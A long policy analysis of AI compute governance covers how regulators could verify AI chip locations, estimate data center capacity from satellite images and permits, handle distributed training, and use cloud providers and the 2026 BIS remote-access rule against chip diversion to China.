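Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared ways of checking a chip's location in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026). They held that a good method has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and assessed five categories against those criteria:

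- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes GPS, pings, and working out a chip's position from the networks it connects to

Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. No other method was secure enough, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough. The researchers recommend that BIS at first let companies use any method that qualifies.

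They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, calculating each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to find. In every scenario, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections.

Inspections are expensive mainly because people have to travel, but an inspector can detect a large diversion in a short visit by checking a random sample of chips. If the owner of a site that should have 10,000 chips has secretly sold 5% of them, an inspector who asks to see 60 chips, chosen at random by serial number, has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one missing. If the owner has sold only 0.5%, the chance drops to 26%.

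With so many scenarios, the result for pings probably doesn't depend on one choice of numbers. But all the scenarios come from the same model, so if smugglers are better at defeating pings than the model allows, every scenario is wrong in the same direction. Only tests against people who are really trying to cheat could show whether smugglers are that good.

In the interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise said that using pings to check chips' locations has serious limitations and that it would be impossible to prevent smuggling completely. The checks would give BIS leads to investigate and force smugglers to spend money on evasion, but how much smuggling that would deter is "unknowable". Inspectors would still have to follow up, because when a chip stops replying to a server in Singapore, its owner may have sold it, unplugged it for repair or lost the network connection, and the missing reply doesn't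 show which.

### The dispute over mandatory checks

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make some form of verification compulsory. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it would require advanced AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" before export and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA may privately disagree. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA representatives had said in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking.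 They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when asked to confirm Foster's account.

NVIDIA's actions since then support Foster. On November 30, 2026, it began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which checks chips' locations partly by timing their replies. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A system operating at that scale is hard to call infeasible. But 100,000 is about one in 200 of the world's frontier AI chips, and these customers have a reason to cooperate because they want to buy more, unlike a front company that plans to buy once and disappear. It is therefore still fair to call the method "untested" against determined smugglers.

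Critics also question how useful it is to know a chip's location. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. That is a good reason not to rely on location alone, since Chinese companies can rent chips abroad without moving them. Location is still useful, because a chip that should be in Singapore but is in Shenzhen is a violation no matter who is using it.

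Some people worry that a mandatory mechanism could become a way to disable chips remotely. The CAIS Action Fund notes that the bill's text rules out reading it as requiring a kill switch. Both sides have commercial interests. Opponents in the industry fear losing exports, while Sputnik reports that three companies that wrote to Congress in support of the bill, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, develop location technology.

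The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism, and lets the department choose among several, including pings and "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic audits need not be random. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound. An owner who knows the date of a visit can bring missing chips back for the day or borrow some, so the 95% in the sampling example would no longer hold.

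The bill had not become law by mid-November. It was one of three chip measures that Congress might add to the annual defense authorization bill, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). Rehman expected the defense bill's final text in December. Even if the chip measure passes this year, mandatory checks may not begin until late 2027. The requirement would apply to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer after it takes effect, so it apparently would not reach the millions already installed abroad unless their owners move them.

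### Chips sold and chips in place

Companies count their sales carefully because they get paid for each chip. Outsiders can't see all of these records, but they can estimate sales fairly closely. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* combines financial reports, executives' comments, analysts' estimates and press reports. Dividing the revenue from a type of chip by its average price gives the approximate number sold. Epoch AI gives most of its figures as a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and converts them to H100 equivalents so that it can add up different kinds of chips. By this measure, NVIDIA's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and chips designed by Google and Amazon provide most of the rest.

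It is much harder to know how many chips each country has. In principle:

chips in a country = chips made and kept there + imports − exports − chips scrapped

Epoch AI also has a database of AI chip imports, based on customs and production figures, which covers the legal part of this sum. When a chip is shipped legally to Malaysia and then smuggled into China, the customs data count it in Malaysia's total instead of China's. If 450,000 chips moved this way, the transit countries' totals would together be 450,000 too high and China's would be 450,000 too low, but the world total would still be correct.

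Epoch AI's world total for AI chip sales includes about 4.5 million chips that it could not trace to an owner. The total would be just as accurate if a few hundred thousand of them had been diverted to unauthorized owners, so diversion can't be detected from an accurate sales figure alone.

### How AI chips rate

Detectability is currently low. Outsiders can learn about a chip's first sale from the seller, but they usually discover later sales through a tip, a leaked document or a long investigation, if at all. Widespread pings could raise the rating to medium because BIS would learn which registered chips had stopped replying, although it would still have to find them.

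AI chips have medium excludability. The United States can stop an open sale to China, and NVIDIA can drop a suspicious customer within weeks, but neither can stop that customer from reselling chips it already has. The controls still seem to limit how many chips Chinese buyers can get. These buyers obtained an estimated 450,000 smuggled chips in two years, while NVIDIA expects enough demand elsewhere for about 6 million a year. But the controls would do little to stop someone who needed only a few hundred chips.

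Quantifiability is high for chips sold, since every chip has a known specification and sellers keep precise accounts that an auditor can check. It is only medium for the chips in a given country, because the figures are accurate for honest importers but may be off by hundreds of thousands of chips for China.

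## Large data centers seen from outside

A smuggled chip is easy to hide, but a hundred thousand chips need a building, a power supply and cooling. Sastry and colleagues base their case for detectability mostly on such buildings. Their example was the Amazon system of 20,000 H100s. NVIDIA's standard server holds eight of these chips and draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the system needs 2,500 servers and 25.5 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling.

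As of late 2026, Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of the largest AI data centers, estimates that the computing equipment at Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws 1,037 megawatts, about 40 times as much as that system. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, draws less, at 946 megawatts. But it has more computing power, equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, compared with 818,000 at New Carlisle.

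Together, the 96 sites in the database could draw 19.6 gigawatts, including cooling, while New York City's demand peaks at 11 gigawatts. Data centers typically use 60–80% of their capacity, which would be roughly 12 to 16 gigawatts for these sites. Sites with such high demand almost always have their own substations, and some also have gas turbines, so the power supply is often as easy to see as the building.

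### From a satellite image to a number of chips

Epoch AI usually hears about a site before looking for it. Its *Methodology* gives the example of Madison County, Mississippi, where news reports had placed new Amazon data centers. Researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, found a group of large buildings, and matched them to an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

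In overhead images, a data center can look like a warehouse or factory. Researchers tell them apart by looking for cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators and a substation. They then combine the images with other records.

| Source | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Progress of construction, type and amount of cooling equipment | Rarely show who owns or uses the chips |
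| Permits | Planned buildings, generators, sometimes the owner | Plans change, and some governments publish nothing |
| Company statements | Power capacity, sometimes the number of chips | Companies choose what to disclose |

In the United States, a data center normally needs an air quality permit because its diesel generators pollute. The application often includes blueprints and the capacity of each generator. However, a search of local records for "data center" may find nothing, because planning documents may use a name such as "Project Nova" or a category such as "Light Industrial", according to Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building an AI data*.

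The next step is to estimate how much heat the cooling equipment can remove, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat:

power for computing equipment = cooling units × capacity of each unit ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. One building at Google's data center in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model, built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, puts the towers' total capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

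The last step is to divide the power by the amount each chip needs:

chips = power for computing equipment ÷ power per chip, including its share of the servers and network

An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.28 kilowatts, and Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, such as the network. A site that supplied 100 megawatts to its computing equipment could therefore power about 69,000 H100s.

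### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI compared the cooling model's estimates with other evidence about the same sites and found that the estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference values. That is good for a method based on counting fans, but the researchers had adjusted the model to fit those values, so it may do worse on new sites. They expect about 80% of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the 100-megawatt site, that range corresponds to between 49,000 and 96,000 H100s.

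That range assumes the analyst knows which chips are inside, but outsiders usually don't. Epoch AI infers the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. A wrong guess about the chips can affect the estimate of computing capacity more than an error in the power estimate. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site's electrical power will grow by two-thirds by late 2028, while its computing capacity will grow 4.5-fold as newer chips arrive, so that each megawatt supports 2.7 times as much computing.

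Misidentifying equipment can cause even larger errors. The researchers once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and the model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. This error was large enough to be obvious, but an error of 50% might not have been.

It helps to estimate a data center's power capacity from several sources. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI found six ways to estimate the capacity of each building, including from the substations, the cooling equipment and the gas turbines. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the researchers settled on 147.

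Companies apparently find such estimates good enough to pay for. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own satellite-based model to customers who want to forecast construction and energy use, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

### How much of the world's compute researchers have located

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced a database of 13 American sites. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the sites in the database held 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because the figure depends on estimates of both the computing power at each site and the total that companies have sold.

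Most of the other half is probably not hidden. The database concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, mostly in the United States, and leaves out many data centers below 100 megawatts. Researchers could find many more with more time. They have also begun to look at China, where substations are often indoors. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a report on Huawei's Horinger data center.

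The 46% is also weak evidence of how well the method would work against someone trying to avoid it, because nearly all these sites belong to companies that announced them, applied for permits or did not mind the publicity. Some sites are hard to assess even when nobody is trying to hide them. Amazon's standard data center, for example, can house tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

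### What a view from outside leaves out

Sites underground or inside other industrial buildings are harder to find, although in 2024 Sastry and colleagues knew of no underground AI supercomputer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that such sites could be found with existing techniques for detecting underground construction, or with infrared satellites that could detect buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature day and night. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that records from the companies that supply other specialized equipment to data centers could also help.

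A visible data center may not contain AI chips. Most large ones run ordinary business software and websites, and satellite images are unlikely to show the difference. Cryptocurrency mines can also be mistaken for AI data centers, because they too use a lot of electricity around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each.

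Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate misses many sites in China and many that companies run for themselves. But an international agency could check even a few thousand sites one by one, if governments let its inspectors in.

What the chips are doing is harder to find out. A satellite cannot distinguish a company training a new model from one answering customers' questions, and it may not be clear which company it is. Epoch AI marks its identification of Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site as "speculative", although Google owns both. An inspector who can put a meter on the power supply does better. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) showed that such a meter can detect training even when the operator has declared that the chips are only running finished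 models. But the operator or its government has to allow the meter, and this is no longer observation from a distance. (The operator can learn much more from its own servers.)

### The chances of finding a secret site

Recent studies of secret facilities mostly estimate how much computing power could stay hidden, not the probability of finding a particular building. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, but they explain why satellites are good at detecting sites with more than 10,000 when nobody is trying to hide them. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square meters but needs large cooling towers or chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building stands out.

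They also use chip records to set a rough upper limit on the size of a secret cluster, which can't contain more chips than the estimated one million or so missing from the records. The actual limit is probably lower, since the missing chips are unlikely to all belong to one owner. Their analysis covers only what is technically possible and assumes that governments cooperate as far as each method requires.

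The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asked how much computing power China could hide from the United States if the two countries agreed to monitor nearly all AI chips. A passage quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A* gives an 80% confidence interval of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement, that both governments act competently, and that the United States never gets "unambiguous evidence" of a violation, though it might have strong suspicions.

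Those percentages of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count would be about 20,000 to 280,000 chips. The group's own median was much higher, at 1.5 million H100 equivalents, because its scenario is set in a future with far more chips. That median also doesn't allow for the chance that someone finds the project later. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, says the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is close to the pessimistic end of the range. Members of the group had different intuitions about secret projects and describe their uncertainty as substantial, so the range is best read as informed judgment.

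Both studies suggest that a government could hide enough chips for a serious project, but only a small fraction of the number its rivals would be using openly. The computing equipment at a secret site with 100,000 H100s would need about 145 megawatts. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, the site would cost about $5.5 billion. Many people would have to build, supply and run it, and any of them might reveal it.

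The largest data centers take almost two years to go from empty land to operation, and satellites pass over them throughout. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that satellites would probably reveal the construction of an underwater data center, but that finding it afterward would be much harder. An agency that starts looking only after an agreement is signed could therefore miss the best chance to detect a site, unless it can search older images.

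### Why training has favored a single site

All of this assumes that a large training run needs a large data center. It usually has, because the chips must communicate with each other throughout the run. In a typical run, each group of chips holds a copy of the same model and works on a different portion of the data. In each step, every group calculates a small change to each of the model's parameters. The groups then combine their changes, update the model and begin the next step together.

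If a model has 100 billion parameters and the change to each takes up 16 bits, one full set of changes is 1.6 trillion bits. A data center connection of 400 gigabits per second could send it in four seconds. A home internet connection of 100 megabits per second would need about four and a half hours, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

A step also can't finish until the slowest participant has, so one faulty chip can hold up all the others. *Agora* (2026), which proposes a way to train models over the internet, says large-scale training has therefore relied on a fast network with a known layout, identical chips, and a single operator whose hardware seldom fails.

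### Training over slower connections

Researchers have weakened each of these requirements. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes a family of methods called DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication training"). Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. If they average every 100 steps instead of after every step, they exchange a hundredth as much data. Later versions continue training while the data is in transit, and one from 2026 can use different kinds of chips and keep training when some of them fail.

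These methods have worked on fairly large models. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes a system for training models with more than 100 billion parameters over slow connections. Its developers believed the system was the largest of its kind at the time. For the more recent Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, the data exchanged between sites was compressed by a factor of 146 with almost no loss of quality. According to Rahman, its chips spent 94.5% of their time computing and very little waiting for the network. Both models are still much smaller than Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024 with 405 billion parameters.

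Large companies, by contrast, use more than one site because a single place may not have enough electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that Google and OpenAI had already combined several data centers to train frontier models. Rahman cites a study of how far this could go, based on a hypothetical network of 23 large data centers linked by 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber and drawing 10 gigawatts in total. Each would draw about 435 megawatts on average, over forty times the size below which satellite detection starts to fail. Observers could easily find the buildings, but they might not realize that all 23 were training the same model.

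Many small sites are a bigger problem for detection because satellites might miss all of them. Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), simulated a developer who tries to evade a strict international agreement by using small sites and ordinary internet connections. In the simulation, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about three times as much as it would in one data center. A government or a rich company could still afford that.

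The penalty grows quickly with scale. Copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging many of them wastes much of the work. Small sites also lack the memory for a very large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. In the simulation, even a run that matched 10²⁶ operations in a single data center would produce a model only about as good as one from an efficient run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about that much compute to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023, although better algorithms would now get more from the same amount.

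Nobody has tested the simulation at this scale. Rahman extrapolated from smaller experiments and mostly assumed that performance would worsen at larger scales. The real penalty could therefore be smaller, especially if the methods keep improving. The simulation also covers only the initial training, and later stages such as reinforcement learning are easier to spread out.

Distributed training is therefore a serious weakness for a rule that has a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and relies on finding buildings. For now, it is a smaller problem for a rule aimed only at the very largest models. Rahman recommends that governments also track chips, examine companies' accounts, protect whistleblowers, and require the registration of clusters with a lot of memory as well as fast ones. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a combination of methods would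 make it "highly unlikely" that such an operation stayed secret. MIRI is promoting an agreement that needs this to be true, and its confidence depends heavily on governments knowing who has the chips, which they do not yet know well enough because of smuggling.

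## Cloud providers

Cloud providers have to know something about their customers to bill them, while a satellite can find a data center but can't identify who uses it. Many frontier labs rent their computing power, so a government that can't easily watch the labs may be able to learn about them from their cloud providers.

### What a provider knows

Providers collect most of this information for their own purposes.

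| Information | Why the provider has it | What it may not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and payment details | Billing | Who owns or funds the customer |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Billing | Whether the customer lets someone else use them |
| Volume of network traffic | Billing and running the network | What the data contains |
| Power draw, temperature and faults | Maintenance | What the computation is for |

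Providers don't normally see a customer's code, training data or model. They own the machines and could in theory look inside, but contracts, privacy law and encryption usually prevent it. A customer who rents whole machines and installs all the software reveals less than one who uses the provider's own training tools. If the provider runs a finished model for its customers, it may handle every question they send.

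A cloud provider may also be several companies. A Bureau of Industry and Security FAQ on the now-rescinded AI Diffusion Rule recognized that different parties can own the building, guard it, own the chips, control access to them over the network, and use them. The owner of the building may know only how much power a tenant draws, while the owner of the chips has the rental contract. A regulator that questions only one of these companies could fail to learn who uses the chips, even if the company answers honestly.

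### Four roles for providers

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that governments use compute providers as intermediaries, much as they already use banks and airlines. Banks verify their customers' identities and help block illicit payments. Airlines keep passenger records and refuse boarding to people who break certain rules. The proposal gives providers four roles:

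- **Securer:** protecting models and data from theft, and large AI services from attacks that could shut them down.
- **Record keeper:** keeping basic information on who used how much compute.
- **Verifier:** checking customers' identities and some facts about their work, such as whether a training run exceeded a legal threshold.
- **Enforcer:** limiting or cutting off access for customers who break the rules.

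Record keeping and verification support detectability and quantifiability, and enforcement depends on excludability. Security doesn't match any of the three criteria, but it protects the stage where control is weakest, because a thief who copies a model's weights can run them on someone else's hardware.

The roles also depend on one another. A provider can't refuse unlicensed developers until it has checked who holds a license, and it can't help investigators after an accident if it has deleted its records. Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the government as a separate matter, so a provider could keep records for years and hand them over only when the law required it.

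The proposal would also cover AI developers that own their data centers or are closely tied to a provider, so that a company couldn't escape the rules by classifying its own use as internal. But a company that supplies itself would be checking its own use, and it has little reason to report itself.

### What a bill can prove

A bill can rule out a very large training run without showing what the customer did. If a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days, the bill will show 7.2 million chip-hours. Even if every chip ran at its peak speed on 8-bit numbers the whole time, the customer could have completed only about 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so it can't have reached 10²⁶ on those machines, whatever software it used.

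A customer renting H100s needs at least 14 million chip-hours to reach 10²⁶ operations. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, that would cost $35 million. This is consistent with Heim and colleagues, who expect their proposals to affect only workloads costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A provider could rule out nearly all other customers using only its billing records.

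The ceiling applies only within one provider's records, so a customer can stay under it by splitting a run among several providers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share records, but this would help only if the providers recognized the customer under different company names.

### Telling training from other work

The provider needs to know whether the few customers above the ceiling are training a model or running one. The two leave different traces. During training, the chips work in sync, so power draw and internal network traffic rise and fall in a regular rhythm, day and night, for weeks. When a model is answering users' questions, small groups of chips work separately, the load follows the users' waking hours, and a steady stream of answers leaves the data center.

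Heim and colleagues concluded that providers could probably develop ways to classify such workloads from the technical data they already have. Their caution was justified in 2024, because most of the direct evidence came from other kinds of computing. In 2020, for example, Bogdan Copos and Sean Peisert used the power draw of a rack of machines at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to identify which scientific programs it was running, with precision and recall of up to about 95%. (Precision is the share of identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases found.) They tested known programs that nobody was trying to disguise. The 2026 study of power meters in data centers is closer to what a regulator would need, because it allowed for false declarations.

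A customer who wants to hide training could run useless calculations during the pauses between steps, which would smooth out the rhythm but waste chip time. Heim and colleagues list robustness against evasion among the unsolved problems.

Reinforcement learning may be harder to classify even when the customer is honest. Most of the computation can go into generating answers, which would look to the provider like a chatbot serving its users, except that few of the answers leave the data center. A classifier built around the older pattern of training could miss this kind of training.

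Cloud providers can't currently tell what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a required safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. With more research, "confidential computing" might let a customer prove that it ran the test without showing the provider its model. This technique encrypts data while a chip is using it, so that even the machine's owner can't read it, and it can produce a signed statement about which program ran.

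### Cutting a customer off

Unlike a chip exporter, a cloud provider can cut off a customer in minutes and restore service just as fast. Microsoft did something similar in July 2025, after the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds a large stake. Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other office services, Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later.

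In the second case, the Guardian reported in August 2025 that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it investigated using its own business records, without reading the customer's data, and in September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. The business records were enough to support a decision, but journalists prompted the investigation. The Guardian also reported that the unit had already moved the recordings and planned to store them with Amazon.

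Neither customer was training a frontier model. Moving a training run that uses 50,000 chips would be much harder than moving files, because few providers have that many chips free. A customer who needs a few hundred chips can choose from many more providers.

A cutoff also can't undo work the customer has finished. If a lab downloads its trained model on Monday and the provider closes the account on Tuesday, the lab still has the model. Early detection therefore matters more in the cloud than a fast cutoff.

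### Customer identity checks

The United States has tried for years to make cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities. President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write such rules in January 2021, in Executive Order 13984, mainly because foreign hackers were renting American servers. Executive Order 14110 added a duty to report foreign customers who trained very capable models. The department proposed a rule covering both in January 2024, but hadn't made it final by the time President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 a year later. The revocation removed the basis for the training reports but left the 2021 order on identity checks in place.

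Heim and colleagues wanted to cover American customers too, at least those using enough compute to train a frontier model. They argued that a domestic company could just as well produce a dangerous model.

Some export licenses now require narrower checks. Under the January 2026 policy on H200 sales to China, an exporter must tell BIS how the buyer screens remote users and list the intended remote users in China and certain other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. These conditions bind only the buyers of particular chips, not cloud companies in general.

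Congress has considered regulating rentals directly. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22, though House passage alone doesn't make a bill law. BIS issued its own rule in November 2026.

### The remote-access rule

The rule closed a gap in export controls, which covered selling advanced chips but not renting them out over a network. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a license to supply these chips to any company headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, wherever the company operates, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*. But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to that same Chinese company. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls, according to the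 law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The new rule leaves much of that position unchanged, because it regulates the chips and not the rental. A company needs a license to export, re-export or transfer an advanced chip if it knows that the chip will go to a data center supplying large amounts of compute to companies from China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule isn't a complete ban.

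| Element | What the rule provides | Criterion it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Applies above 12,000,000 TPP, roughly 758 H100s | Quantifiability |
| Linked data centers | Adds up sites that work as a unified whole | Detectability and quantifiability |
| Headquarters test | Covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a listed country | Detectability |
| Knowledge standard | Applies to a supplier that knows about the prohibited use | Detectability |
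| Later changes in use | Requires a license if a data center starts serving such customers after it gets the chips | Detectability and excludability |
| 90-day deadline | Existing suppliers must get a license or face future export restrictions | Excludability |

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these don't pose the same threat to national security. But a recommender system can run on the same chips as a language model, so a provider that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is doing. The provider again faces the problem of classifying workloads, and this time the customer has a reason to mislead it.

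It isn't entirely clear whose use counts toward the 12,000,000 threshold. The rule's summary refers to compute for "companies", while its explanation of the control refers to "an entity". If BIS adds up the use of all covered customers at a site, ten small Chinese companies with 100 H100s each would together exceed the limit, although none could train a frontier model in a reasonable time. If BIS counts each customer separately, a large developer could divide its work among subsidiaries that appear unrelated. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the way it adds up use as subjects for public comment.

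**Linked data centers** are sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. If they were not counted together, an operator could place 700 H100s in each of several nearby buildings and stay below the limit at each one. The rule works less well when a customer links the sites. For example, a Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of fourteen unrelated providers, for a total of 9,800, or about thirteen times the threshold. It could then connect the sites using training methods designed for slow networks. The sites might meet the definition, but no single provider would know.

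**Headquarters and ultimate parent.** This test covers a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company, which a test based on the customer's address would miss. It is weaker when ownership is hidden or divided. A front company can name a local citizen as its owner, and a company with three unrelated Chinese shareholders, each holding 30%, might have no parent. BIS therefore expects exporters and data centers to look for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) likewise advises exporters to trace a company to its "ultimate beneficial" owners, the people who ultimately profit from it. Banks do this routinely, but many young cloud companies have never had to.

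The rule also covers indirect access, such as a Chinese lab renting through a Thai reseller. The data center's operator may see only the reseller's name and traffic.

In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A provider therefore takes a legal risk if it rents 5,000 chips to a new company with no website and asks no questions. But a provider that asks reasonable questions and receives well-forged documents may not have violated the rule, even if a Chinese developer ends up using the chips. The standard makes careless companies more careful, but it also gives determined customers a reason to forge better documents.

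BIS counts a change in how someone uses a chip as a transfer, even if the chip doesn't move. A data center abroad that bought its chips legally in 2025 could therefore need a license before taking on a large Chinese customer in 2027. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule applies to whoever has the chips, even if they took no part in the original sale. The rule also covers American chips built into foreign-made servers, because it has no exemption for products with a small share of American content.

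Data centers that were already serving such customers have until about February 17, 2027 to get a license. BIS would learn a great deal from their applications about which Chinese companies rent American chips, and where. But some operators may hesitate to apply. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal are "contestable," so an application could look like an admission that those rentals were illegal.

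The penalty for missing the deadline is future export restrictions, which work best against a company that wants more chips. NVIDIA releases faster chips almost every year, so BIS has considerable power over any provider that plans to stay in business, but less over one that expects to close in two years.

In practice, the rule cannot restrict some providers. A Chinese cloud company that runs Huawei chips, for example, needs nothing from an American supplier. The new control also appears not to cover a data center inside the United States that rents to a Chinese customer, because a chip that an American company buys and installs in Virginia has never been exported. American officials could at least question that data center's operator directly.

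BIS can also put pressure on governments. It has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists import restrictions and new license requirements among the possible consequences. These measures could strengthen the rule where BIS has few inspectors, but they would also punish companies that had nothing to do with the evasion.

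The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS still has to answer the comments and decide on the licenses.

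### The first weeks

NVIDIA had begun to restrict rentals before the rule appeared. On November 9, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that the company's overseas cloud partners had to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese. This quota is much looser than the rule for a large provider. If it applied to capacity, a data center with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the number at which the government now requires a license.

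After the rule took effect, chips intended for such rentals apparently began to come onto the market. Stan (2026), in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, cites three people who told CNBC that sellers were offering unusually many NVIDIA processors, including thousands of B300s, one of the company's most advanced chips. Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, attributed the surge to the rule and said one seller had given it as the reason. The other two people said the chips had been meant for data centers that rent to Chinese companies. Asian data centers were also seeking American customers for their spare capacity, and rental prices had dipped.

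This is fairly good evidence that the rule changed behavior, because a provider that expected to evade it easily wouldn't sell its chips. But the evidence comes from a handful of people within a week of the rule, and one of them runs a business that profits from resales. It also doesn't show where the chips will go next. Some may reach American companies short of capacity, and others may be smuggled into China. Stan reports that vendors in Shenzhen still had B300 servers for sale, and one vendor said he also sold NVIDIA chips to Russians and Iranians. Even before the rule, Downing put the black-market price of a B300 rack at $2.8 million. A Chinese company that can no longer rent chips has more reason to pay such prices, so the rule could increase smuggling even as it reduces the total compute Chinese companies get.

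The effects on the host countries may be larger. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, reports that investors and lenders are reassessing Malaysian projects that depend on Chinese demand for AI. NVIDIA has reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, which would also affect customers with no connection to China.

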